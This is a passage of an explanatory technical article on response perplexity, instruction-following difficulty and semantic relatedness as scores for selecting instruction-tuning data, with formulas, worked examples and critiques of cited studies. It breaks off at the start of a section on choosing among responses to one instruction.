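# Perplexity and semantic relatedness as signals for selecting instruction-tuning data

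## What do response perplexity and semantic relatedness measure?

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that teaches a language model to follow requests rather than just continue text. Developers start from a pretrained model (the base model) and train it further on pairs of an instruction and a response, such as a question and its answer or a programming task and working code. The model still learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), but training usually scores only its predictions of the response tokens. Many papers call this stage supervised fine-tuning.

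Developers rarely need every available instruction-response pair, and response perplexity and semantic relatedness are two scores for deciding which ones to keep. Both take little compute, but neither measures whether a response is correct. Response perplexity measures how hard the response is for a particular language model to predict, given the instruction. Semantic relatedness measures how close the instruction and response are in meaning, as estimated by a model that turns text into vectors.

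### Why developers train on a subset

*A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways of making instruction data. Researchers rewrite older language-processing datasets as instructions using templates, or they have a strong model write the instruction-response pairs. Both methods produce large collections quickly, but the data tends to be repetitive, narrow in variety and inconsistent in quality. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled a pool of 5.8 million pairs, most of them from just two collections. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) starts from 2.0 million. Training on all the data in such a pool costs money, and some of it may not improve the model.

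Much of the hope that a small dataset could beat a large one comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on exactly 1,000 prompt-response pairs. The researchers picked 750 from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the other 250 themselves in a uniform style. Crowd workers compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model tuned on 52,000 machine-written pairs from the Alpaca dataset.

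That last comparison changes both the source and the number of pairs, so it does not isolate the effect of choosing good ones. In a smaller test that comes closer, from the same paper, Zhou and colleagues tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange pairs that had passed their filters for quality and style, and another on 2,000 unfiltered pairs. The model tuned on filtered pairs scored about half a point higher on a six-point scale of helpfulness. Making the filtered set up to sixteen times larger brought no further gain. But the filters were rules of thumb about votes, length and phrasing, and Zhou and colleagues concede that curating data this way takes a lot of labour and scales badly. This is why there is interest in scores that a machine can compute.

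### The selection procedure

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) formally defines the goal as finding the k pairs in a pool that produce the strongest model after tuning, where k is the selection budget. Solving this directly is infeasible because it would require training a model on every possible subset. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, describe the usual shortcut of scoring each pair separately and taking pairs in order of score until the budget runs out. This treats a pair's value as more or less independent of the other pairs selected. Two near-copies get nearly the same score, so the method selects both or neither.

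Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, run the whole procedure in a clean form:

1. Compute the score for every pair in the pool.
2. Rank the pairs and keep a fixed share, from 1% to 75%.
3. Fine-tune the base model on that share.
4. Fine-tune the same base model on a random subset of the same size, and compare the two.

Which end of the ranking to keep, or whether to keep the middle, is a separate decision that the score does not settle.

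The random subset in step 4 shows whether a method offers anything beyond a smaller training set, provided that the starting model, training settings and random seed stay the same (*OnceSelect*, 2026). But papers on selection usually compare their model with one trained on the full dataset, or with other well-known models, according to *Take the Essence and Discard the Dross* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2024). That is a weak test, because Pandia and colleagues found that accuracy on three multiple-choice datasets levelled off at or before half of the data for most methods, including random choice. A selector that matches the full dataset with half the pairs may therefore be no better than random choice. One random draw can also be lucky, so Ivison and colleagues average three.

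Subsets can be matched in size by number of pairs or by number of tokens. Two subsets with the same number of pairs can differ greatly in tokens, so a score that tends to select long responses gives its model more text to train on. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) avoids this by dividing its ranked data into three bins with roughly equal token counts.

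### Surprisal and response perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of the actual next token is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit if the logarithm is base 2.

Response perplexity averages the surprisal over the response and then undoes the logarithm. For an instruction x and a response y of N tokens, *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) defines it as

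PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over the N response tokens, log is the natural logarithm, and p is the probability of each token given the instruction and the response so far.

If a response has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the probability of the whole response is their product, 1/64. The tokens' surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, which total 6 bits and average 1.5. The perplexity is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83. Natural logarithms give the same result if the exponential also uses base e. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at every step.

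If the response had eight tokens, with the same four probabilities repeated, its probability would drop to 1/4,096 and its total surprisal would double to 12 bits, but its perplexity would stay at 2.83. Perplexity depends on the average surprisal per token, so length alone does not raise it.

A program computes response perplexity by feeding the instruction and the existing response to a language model in one forward pass, without generating any text. The pass yields token probabilities at every position, and the program looks up the probability of each actual response token. It ignores the surprisal of the instruction, which serves only as context.

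The scoring model, which is the language model that supplies the probabilities, need not be the model being trained. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024), a paper on selecting responses for consistent style, scores programming data with Llama 3 8B and then uses that data to train CodeLlama 7B. A response's perplexity therefore depends on the scoring model. Raw values are hard to compare between models that split text into different tokens, because the models average over different units. Perplexity also varies with subject matter. With Llama 3 8B as the scoring model, *SCAR* reports a mean of 1.85 for a set of human answers to programming questions and 4.42 for a set of human answers to general questions. Applying a single cut-off to a mixed pool would therefore select partly by topic.

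Papers use "perplexity" to refer to different quantities. Yin and Rush first tune a model on examples of the target task, then compute each data point's perplexity under that model. Other selection methods use Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), which is the response's perplexity given the instruction divided by its perplexity without the instruction.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that an encoder model produces for a text. Developers train encoders of this kind so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of semantic relatedness is the cosine of the angle between the instruction's vector u and the response's vector v:

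cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a numerator of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on direction. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction.

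Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and no single entry has an obvious meaning. Necula and colleagues compute the score with a small public encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They embed the full prompt (the task description and the input) and the response separately, then take the cosine between the two embeddings. They call the result "alignment", which is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems to human values.

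Semantic relatedness, as used here, concerns whether a training pair's response fits its own instruction. It is easy to confuse with a different method that also uses cosine similarity. Ivison and colleagues, like Yin and Rush, compare each training pair with sample questions from the task they want the model to do well on, which shows only whether the pair resembles that task.

### What each score costs

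Response perplexity needs one forward pass through a language model for each pair. Semantic relatedness needs two passes through an encoder, one for the instruction and one for the response, but the encoder can be much smaller than the language model. Ivison and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes roughly 2N arithmetic operations per token, where N is now the number of parameters. By that estimate, an encoder with 110 million parameters, a size that Li and colleagues use for code, needs about one seventieth of the computation of an 8-billion-parameter scoring model.

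The difference matters because a selector has to score the whole pool, including the data it discards. Training takes about 6N operations per token on the same estimate. Suppose a developer scores a pool with a language model as large as the one being trained, keeps a tenth of the tokens and trains on them for two passes. For every token in the pool, scoring takes 2N operations, while training takes only 0.1 × 2 × 6N = 1.2N. With the same total compute, the developer could have skipped the scoring and trained for two passes on a random 27% of the pool, so beating a random subset of equal size is not enough to show that a perplexity filter is worth its compute. Using a smaller scoring model or reusing the scores for more than one training run reduces the scoring compute per run.

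### How researchers judge the resulting models

Experiments on these filters report their results in four main ways, and each can mislead.

The *length-controlled win rate* is an AlpacaEval score adjusted for answer length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge model compares the tested model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Judges of this kind favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same model's win rate rose from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The paper corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to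 zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length, and that model's win rates then ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that another model's controlled rate still moved between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed. The correction also covers only length. Dubois and colleagues mention that judges also prefer lists, and a filter that changes the style of the training responses could benefit from that bias. The figures are not directly comparable across papers either, because the judge can differ. Li and colleagues, for example, use Llama 3 70B instead of the benchmark's usual GPT-4 Turbo.

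Pass@1, the common measure for code, is the share of programming problems that a model solves with a single generated program. A computer runs the program against tests, so style doesn't affect the score. Pass@10 is looser because it allows ten attempts. Pandia and colleagues report only pass@10, which makes their coding figures look higher than pass@1 would. A program can also pass the tests but fail on inputs that the tests leave out. The best-known set, HumanEval, has 164 problems, so with one program per problem, each extra success adds 0.6 percentage points.

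*Validation perplexity* uses the formula above to evaluate the tuned model on responses held back from training, and lower is better. It is precise and takes little compute, but researchers disagree about whether it tracks the quality of what the model writes. While training LIMA, Zhou and colleagues found that validation perplexity got worse as the quality of the generated answers, rated by ChatGPT, improved, and they chose their final model by hand. Necula and colleagues still rely on the measure, citing a 2025 study by Harada and colleagues in its support. The two training setups were very different. LIMA was trained with fifteen passes over 1,000 long answers, whereas Necula and colleagues made three passes over about 275,000 examples, many with answers of a few words. Predicting the right answer is almost the same task as producing it when the answer is a single label, but not when it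 is an essay, so validation perplexity deserves less trust for essays.

*Scores from a judge model.* Researchers also ask a strong model to grade answers on a scale or to pick the better of two. The judge's choices can match people's well. In the LIMA study, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, and the workers agreed with each other 82% of the time. But a judge can favor a pleasant style over a correct result. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general pairs with one tuned on 1,000 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers to mathematics questions, even though a significant number of them were wrong. Necula and colleagues tell their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, to check correctness and ignore unnecessary polish, but they do not show it the reference answer. They grade 100 answers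 at each checkpoint, and the confidence intervals of their bins overlap heavily, so a small gap in their judge scores is weak evidence of a real difference.

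## Do the two signals measure the same thing?

Response perplexity and semantic relatedness overlap, but neither can replace the other. The argument for treating them as substitutes is that Li and colleagues use both to estimate one quantity, *instructional surprisal*. They describe it as how surprising the content of a response (its ideas, solutions and approach) is as an answer to the instruction. For example, when asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 Turbo reliably suggests standard ones such as merge sort, while a person might suggest StoogeSort, which is correct but very slow.

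Their formal definition is the surprisal of the whole response y given its instruction x, which is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens:

S(y | x) = −log p(y | x) = −Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The verbal definition covers only content, but the formula sums over every token, including those that reflect only grammar or style.

Li and colleagues wanted a substitute for perplexity because it takes a lot of computation on a large pool and because they could not train an outside scoring model together with their own ranker. Their ranker instead passes embeddings of the instruction and the response through a small neural network, which learns how to score the pair. Necula and colleagues adapted their "alignment" score from this work, but they use the plain cosine between the two embeddings. They test whether a high score marks a more useful example, whereas Li and colleagues care more about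 keeping surprisal consistent across a dataset than about its level.

### The origin in reading research

The idea that relatedness can stand in for surprisal comes from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. According to surprisal theory, proposed in 2001, the effort of reading a word grows with its surprisal. Researchers measure that effort through eye movements, reading times or the N400, a dip in the brain's electrical activity that comes about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word is harder to process.

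Words that fit the topic of the preceding text also tend to be easier to read. In 2015, Sayeed and colleagues went a step further and estimated surprisal from embeddings. They set the probability of a word w after a context h proportional to the cosine between their vectors:

p(w | h) ∝ cos(w, h)

*Through the Looking Glass*, a paper on eye tracking and language models, points out that predictability and similarity are bound to correlate because language models and embeddings both learn from which words occur together. But this correlation doesn't make one a measure of the other.

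### How far the two agree on single words

In *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021) measured the overlap directly. They used 1,160 English sentences whose target words ranged from expected to implausible. For example, "It's hard to admit when one is wrong" also appeared with "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened" in place of "wrong". They used GPT-2 and a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that compresses the preceding text into one running state, to compute each target word's surprisal and the cosine between its embedding and the average embedding of all the words before it.

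The correlation between cosine and surprisal was −0.48 in GPT-2 and −0.20 in the recurrent network. The sign is negative because related words are less surprising. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in surprisal that a linear relationship with cosine accounts for, which is about 23% in GPT-2 and 4% in the recurrent network.

The researchers also had N400 recordings from 44 people who had read the sentences. Adding cosine to the recurrent network's surprisal improved the prediction of the N400, but adding it to GPT-2's surprisal did not. GPT-2's probabilities seem to have already captured the part of relatedness that mattered for the N400. This supports using surprisal in place of relatedness, but not the reverse, because cosine left most of the variation in GPT-2's surprisal unexplained.

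Eye-tracking data led to a different answer. Frank argued in 2017 that relatedness has no effect of its own on reading times after accounting for surprisal. Salicchi, Chersoni and Lenci (2023), in *A study on surprisal and semantic relatedness for eye-tracking data prediction*, tested this on recordings of 33 people reading an Agatha Christie novel and 84 people reading 55 short texts. They predicted how long and how often readers looked at each word, first from basic facts such as its length and frequency, then adding GPT-2's surprisal, the cosine between the word and its preceding context, or both. They computed the cosine once with static vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs, and once with vectors from BERT, an encoder whose vector for a word depends on the sentence.

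The table shows misfit, with a penalty for extra predictors, averaged over three eye-movement measures. Lower values are better, and only values from the same set of texts can be compared.

| Added to the basic facts | Novel, static vectors | Novel, BERT vectors | Short texts, static vectors | Short texts, BERT vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61,466 | 61,466 | 619 | 619 |
| Cosine | 60,982 | 60,151 | 437 | 196 |
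| Surprisal | 60,492 | 60,492 | 391 | 391 |
| Both | 60,286 | 59,566 | 279 | 67 |

Using both scores gave the best fit in every column, so each contributed something the other lacked. Salicchi and colleagues suggest that surprisal reflects how well a word continues the sequence so far, while relatedness reflects whether its meaning belongs to the same field. The BERT columns probably overstate the cosine's contribution, because the researchers chose the BERT layer whose cosines correlated best with the same eye-movement data. The static vectors were not selected this way, and they still improved the fit.

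The choice of embedding can matter even more. Østergaard, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings*, computed relatedness in ten ways for Dutch texts and used the reading times and N400 recordings of 56 people. The estimated effect of relatedness on the N400 changed sign depending on whether they used word embeddings or sentence embeddings, the kind that data selectors use. Only two of their 20 analyses favoured any effect of relatedness beyond that of predictability, both weakly, and in one of the two, people unexpectedly read related words more slowly. Measured "semantic relatedness" therefore depends on the encoder, which makes it an unreliable estimate of any other quantity.

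### From words to whole responses

Li and colleagues adapt the 2015 formula to instruction tuning by replacing the word and context vectors with embeddings of the response and the instruction. They warn that simple cosine similarity may miss complex dependencies between the two texts, and note that some studies have found important differences between relatedness and surprisal.

Dividing cosines by their sum doesn't always give valid probabilities, because cosines can be negative. Suppose only three words could come next, with cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.75, 0.375 and −0.125, and the last has no surprisal because a negative number has no real logarithm. Rescaling the cosines to run from 0 to 1 removes the minus sign but makes the probabilities far too even. A perfect match would score 1 and a word at a right angle to the context 0.5, so the best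 possible word could be only twice as likely as an unrelated one. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that mostly sit near a right angle to the context, the perfect match would get a probability of about 1 in 25,000, whereas a language model can give an obvious next word a probability close to 1.

Turning scores into probabilities also requires dividing each score by the total over all possible outcomes. This is feasible for words, because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible response to an instruction. A language model instead normalises at each token, so the product of the token probabilities needs no further division. The cosine between two whole texts doesn't split into per-token steps.

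The missing total would not matter for comparing two responses to the same instruction, because it would cancel out. But a selector usually has one response per instruction and ranks pairs with different instructions against each other. If Z(x) is the total for instruction x, the formula gives

S(y | x) = −log cos(x, y) + log Z(x)

and the unknown second term varies from one instruction to the next. An open-ended request might have a great many related responses, and a narrow question only a few. So even if the proportionality held exactly for each instruction, ranking a pool by cosine would not rank it by surprisal.

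Perplexity has a smaller problem of its own. Li and colleagues call it a monotonic transformation of the surprisal of the whole response, meaning that the two always put responses in the same order. That is true only for responses of the same length, because perplexity depends on the average:

log PPL(y | x) = S(y | x) / N

If four tokens that the model predicts with certainty are added to the earlier four-token example, the joint probability stays at 1/64 and the total surprisal at 6 bits, but the perplexity falls from 2.83 to 1.68. A less probable response can even have a lower perplexity than a more probable one. For example, a response of 16 tokens with 1 bit of surprisal each has a total surprisal of 16 bits, which makes it far less probable than the four-token example, but its perplexity is only 2.

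Even the total can overstate how surprising an idea is. "Use merge sort" and "Merge sort would work here" give the same advice, but the model divides probability between them because they are different strings. If there are enough ways to phrase an answer, each phrasing is improbable even when the advice is predictable.

Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel (2024), in *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory*, deal with this for single words by counting the probability of similar alternatives. Their measure is

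−log Σ z(w, w′) p(w′ | context)

where the sum runs over all words w′, and z is the similarity between w and w′ on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose "quicksort" has a probability of 0.1, "mergesort" has 0.3, their similarity is 0.9, and no other word resembles either. The ordinary surprisal of "quicksort" is 3.32 bits. The adjusted sum is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, which gives only 1.43 bits. If z is 0 for every pair of different words, the measure reduces to ordinary surprisal.

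Meister and colleagues tested whether this improved predictions of reading times beyond ordinary surprisal. With embedding-based similarity, it improved them on Natural Stories and Dundee, two collections of long texts, but not on Brown or Provo, whose texts are shorter. This lends some support to combining probability with meaning, but not to the 2015 formula, which compares a word with its context. Meister and colleagues instead compared a word with the other words that could have appeared in its place.

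*Information Value* (Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández, 2023) had already described a version for whole utterances. A language model generates up to 100 plausible replies to the same context, and the score is the actual reply's distance from them. The researchers compared this score with surprisal as a predictor of how acceptable people found a text. On spoken dialogue, the best version of the score had a correlation of −0.70 with the ratings, against −0.51 for the best version of surprisal. On written dialogue, the correlations were −0.58 and −0.46. On Wikipedia sentences, surprisal predicted the ratings much better, at −0.56 against −0.23.

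The materials probably explain much of this pattern. Nine in ten dialogue replies were random lines from elsewhere in the collection, so they were easy to detect with a measure of meaning. The Wikipedia sentences had been machine-translated into another language and back, which damages wording more than topic. Using the method to select data would also take far more computation than using perplexity, because it requires generating many responses to every instruction.

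### Likely or unlikely, related or unrelated

The table illustrates the difference with invented responses to one instruction, "Explain how to sort a list of numbers". Their positions are what one would expect from a typical scoring model and encoder, not measurements.

| | Related to the instruction | Unrelated to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely** (low perplexity) | A standard explanation of merge sort. Also the instruction itself, repeated several times. | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |
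| **Unlikely** (high perplexity) | StoogeSort: swap the first and last numbers if they are in the wrong order, then sort the first two thirds of the list, the last two thirds, and the first two thirds again. | "The last ferry leaves the island at twenty to six." |

The stock refusal has low perplexity because most of it is easy to predict, even if a base model gives its first words low probability. It doesn't mention numbers or sorting, so its cosine should also be low. The repeated instruction has low perplexity because language models readily copy text they have just seen, and high relatedness because its wording is nearly identical to the instruction, but it teaches nothing about sorting. StoogeSort is an unusual but correct solution. A filter that keeps low perplexity would tend to drop it and keep the refusal, while a filter that keeps high relatedness would tend to do the opposite.

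Right and wrong answers can also share a cell. Quicksort, another standard method, picks one number and puts the smaller ones before it and the larger ones after it. A common mistake in writing it is to forget any others equal to that number, which loses duplicates. An explanation with this mistake would get almost the same score as a correct one on both signals.

The rows and columns are not independent, because relatedness affects language models' predictions. In *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, Michaelov and Bergen (2022) gave eight models sentences with absurd endings. After "Meg will go to the park to walk her", the expected word is "dog", and both "tail" and "tyre" are nonsense. The models almost always gave words like "tail" a higher probability than words like "tyre", because words like "tail" are related to the expected word or to the events described.

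Relatedness can affect the probability a model gives a sentence even more than whether the sentence makes sense. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) paired odd but possible sentences, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", with impossible versions that end in a related word, such as "brake". It tested 35 base models, including some from the Llama 3 family that Li and colleagues use for scoring. On the 154 English pairs, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. In a separate series of models, performance never rose above chance at any size from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The impossible sentences all gave an object a role that only a living thing can play, so the result may not apply to other errors. But it suggests that a response's perplexity can be low partly because the response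 stays on topic, whether or not it makes sense.

### What drives perplexity in real responses

Li and colleagues define instructional surprisal in terms of content, so they needed to show that perplexity depends more on content than on style. They first used a regression to predict the perplexity of LIMA responses from semantic and stylistic features. The semantic features were embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the same encoder that Necula and colleagues use. The stylistic features included function words (such as "the" and "of"), punctuation, layout and readability. The coefficients had an average size of 1.193 for semantic features and 0.236 for stylistic features.

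That is a fivefold gap, but not necessarily a fivefold difference in influence, because a coefficient's size depends on the scale of the feature and on what else is in the regression. The embeddings also describe only the response, so the test shows that what a response is about helps to predict its perplexity, but not whether its closeness to the instruction does.

A second test brings the instruction in. Li and colleagues split each response into content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and any code) and function words. They then estimated the conditional mutual information between each group and the instruction, which is how much knowing the instruction helps to predict one group of words when the other group is already known. For content words, it is the average of

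log [ p(content words | instruction, function words) / p(content words | function words) ]

IFD makes a similar comparison for the whole response, and in that sense it measures relatedness through probabilities instead of embeddings. The result was 0.40 for content words and 0.15 for function words on LIMA, and 0.49 and 0.03 on programming questions from StackExchange.

The direction of the result is convincing, since an instruction about sorting helps much more in predicting which nouns will follow than in predicting how often "the" will. The exact figures deserve less weight because Llama 3 8B, which supplied the probabilities, was trained on running text, not on sentences with their content and function words separated. Counting all code as content probably also widens the gap on StackExchange.

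Li and colleagues also state that content words explain 283.67% of the variance in perplexity, and function words 4.01%. The first figure can't be a share of the variance, because it exceeds 100%. It looks like a ratio of two variances, which would mean that the variance in perplexity was about 2.8 times as large for the content words as for the whole response.

Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite human answers to LIMA instructions, keeping the content but changing the wording, and also answer the same instructions from scratch. The human answers had a mean perplexity of 4.42, the rewritten ones 4.02 and the fresh ones 2.51. Perplexity fell much more when the content was new than when only the wording changed. But Li and colleagues had first removed the instructions for which rewriting changed the perplexity too much, leaving 407 of the original 1,000, so the small effect of wording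 is partly a result of that filter.

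## Should a selector keep responses the model finds likely or unlikely?

A perplexity score ranks the pairs in a pool, but a developer still has to decide which part of the ranking to train on. Researchers have argued for the most likely responses, the least likely and those in between. The evidence favours likely responses when the selector chooses among several answers to the same instruction. Most selectors choose among different instructions, where the best rule has varied with the subject and the amount of data selected.

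### The competing rules

Every rule starts with the pairs sorted from lowest to highest response perplexity. With a budget of k pairs, the rules then differ:

- Lowest perplexity: keep the first k pairs.
- Highest perplexity: keep the last k pairs.
- Middle band: discard both ends and take k pairs from what remains.
- Highest IFD below 1: score each response again without its instruction, divide the first score by the second, discard pairs whose ratio is 1 or more, and keep the k highest of the rest.

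A response has low perplexity when the model finds it likely. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) argue in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* that training on such responses helps protect the broad abilities a model gains in pretraining. Instruction data is much smaller than pretraining data, but it can still damage those abilities if the responses look very different from what the model would expect. The model may forget skills or pick up accidental patterns. Familiar responses should teach it to follow instructions while changing it less.

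The opposite rule is to keep responses the model finds unlikely. At each position, training raises the model's score for the response's next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. This factor is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1, so likely responses teach the model little. But an unlikely token has just as large an effect when it is a mistake. Ivison and colleagues test this rule under the name "top-ppl". *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) uses it as its perplexity baseline, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the scoring model.

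The middle band is a compromise that skips both what the model already knows and the end of the ranking where errors and noise should collect. Papers disagree about how wide the middle is. *InstructDiff* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the middle tenth of the ranking. *PPL-Factory* (Zhang and Gross, 2026) sets the limits at the 10th and 80th percentiles when selecting plain text for a language model to continue. That band leans towards the easier half and holds 70% of the pool, so selecting a smaller share requires a further rule for choosing within it.

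### Where the IFD rule came from

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced IFD in *From Quantity to Quality* because they distrusted plain loss, the average surprisal per token and thus the logarithm of perplexity. A response can have a high loss simply because its text is hard to predict, whatever the instruction. They considered loss a reasonable measure of difficulty when models had to learn new knowledge during fine-tuning. But they argued that large models learn most of their knowledge in pretraining and then need to learn to follow instructions, so the score should isolate the difficulty of following the instruction.

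Their procedure had four steps:

1. Sort the instructions into 100 clusters by their embeddings and take ten pairs from each.
2. Train the base model on those 1,000 pairs for one pass, so that it has some experience of following instructions.
3. With this model, compute the loss of every response in the pool with its instruction and without it, and divide the first by the second.
4. Discard pairs with a ratio above 1 and keep the highest of the rest.

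The cut-off at 1 is meant to filter out mismatched pairs. Relevant context should make a text easier to predict, so if the instruction makes the response harder to predict, the two probably don't belong together.

In a test of this method on the Alpaca dataset, three people compared a model tuned on the top 5% with the official Alpaca model on 100 instructions. The majority preferred the new model on 49 and the official one on 26, with 25 ties. But the new model scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 36.5% against 41.7%. The result was closer on another dataset, WizardLM, where a model tuned on the top 10% had 37 wins and 31 losses.

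The same study tested the alternatives on Alpaca, with ChatGPT as judge. Models tuned on the responses with the highest plain loss did much worse than the official model, and those tuned on the examples with the lowest IFD did worst of all. The first round of training helped but was not essential. Without it, a model tuned on the top 10% of examples by IFD still beat one tuned on the full dataset.

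Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, then made the method much faster. They dropped the first round of training, replaced the ratio of losses with a ratio of perplexities, and computed that ratio with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Scoring Alpaca took 8 minutes, compared with 161 using Llama 2 7B, the model they were going to train. Llama 2 7B is more than fifty times the size of GPT-2, and Yin and Rush found that perplexity-based selection makes the best use of compute only when the trained model is about five times the size of the scoring model.

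*Superfiltering* compared selectors by having GPT-4 judge each resulting model against one tuned on all of Alpaca. The score is wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, plus 1, so 1 means a draw. With 5% of the data, selecting by GPT-2's IFD scored 1.13, random selection 0.94 and selecting by GPT-2's plain perplexity 0.26. IFD computed by Llama 2 7B itself scored highest, at 1.30, but took longer to compute.

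### What IFD measures

The perplexity version of IFD has an exact meaning in information theory. Let p(y) be the probability of the response without its instruction. Taking the negative logarithm of the ratio and substituting the definition of perplexity gives

−log IFD(x, y) = (1/N) · [log p(y | x) − log p(y)] = (1/N) · log [p(y | x) / p(y)]

The last logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* between the instruction and the response. It measures how much more probable the instruction makes the response, and it is zero if the instruction makes no difference and negative if it makes the response less probable. So −log IFD is the scoring model's estimate of the pointwise mutual information per token.

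A ratio of 0.37, for example, means that the instruction multiplies the probabilities of the response tokens by a geometric mean of 1/0.37, or about 2.7. At a ratio of 0.9, the factor is only 1.1. Selecting the examples with the highest IFD below 1 therefore keeps responses that depend only weakly on their instructions.

Selecting for high instruction-following difficulty (IFD) keeps pairs whose instruction does little to help the model predict the response, which is almost the reverse of keeping pairs with high semantic relatedness. *From Quantity to Quality* argues that when an instruction already makes its response easy to predict, the model has little left to learn about following it. But an instruction like "write a story" also does little to predict any particular response, because many different stories would satisfy it. A rewritten sentence is easier to predict because it repeats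 most of the words in its instruction. The Alpaca data fit this explanation. Among the 5% of pairs with the highest IFD, the most common requests were to write a story (119 pairs) or generate one (98), while rewriting a sentence (155) and editing one (89) were the most common in the lowest 5%. The paper interprets this as a preference for creativity and deep understanding. It also means that IFD selects partly by type of task, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a response is a good example of its type.

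Response length also affects IFD, because the formula divides by N. Suppose an instruction provides 20 nats of pointwise mutual information in total. A 10-token response then averages 2 nats per token and has an IFD of 0.14, while a 500-token response averages 0.04 nats per token and has an IFD of 0.96. Long responses often have a high IFD because their opening sentences reveal the subject, and the instruction then adds little to the prediction of later tokens. *T-SHIRT* (2025) shows this by breaking IFD down by token and highlighting the tokens that the instruction barely affects.

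The cut-off at 1 doesn't reliably remove mismatched pairs. An irrelevant instruction may leave the response about as predictable as it would be without one, so the ratio may land just above or just below 1. If it lands just below, the pair passes the cut-off and goes to the top of the ranking.

The loss version measures something else. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share of the response's surprisal that the instruction removes. Both versions are still in use, and *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* describes IFD as a comparison of "loss or perplexity", as if the choice made no difference. The two always agree on whether a pair is above or below 1, but they can rank the pairs below 1 differently:

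| Loss with the instruction | Loss without it | Loss ratio | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

In the first two rows, the instruction lowers the loss by the same amount, so the perplexity ratios are equal, but the loss ratio ranks the second pair well above the first. The third pair ranks above the first by loss ratio but below it by perplexity ratio. When the instruction lowers the loss equally, the loss ratio favors responses that were harder to predict without the instruction. It therefore brings back some of the preference for high loss that IFD was meant to remove.

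Examples with a high IFD are not reliably good demonstrations in a prompt, though they may still be useful for training. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* used the perplexity version of IFD, placing one pair in the prompt as a demonstration and measuring how far the IFD of related pairs fell. The 10% of pairs with the highest IFD and the 10% that helped most as demonstrations shared 10.1% of their members on one dataset and 14.4% on another. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%. Over the whole ranking the correlations were weakly positive, at 0.39 and 0.26, although the paper's abstract calls the relationship negative. In the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B tuned on the top 10% by IFD beat the version tuned on all the data on both datasets, with scores of 1.20 and 1.19 on the scale where 1 is a draw.

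### Choosing among responses to the same instruction

Zhang and colleagues call their method GRAPE. It keeps the set of instructions fixed and uses probability only to decide which response to train on:

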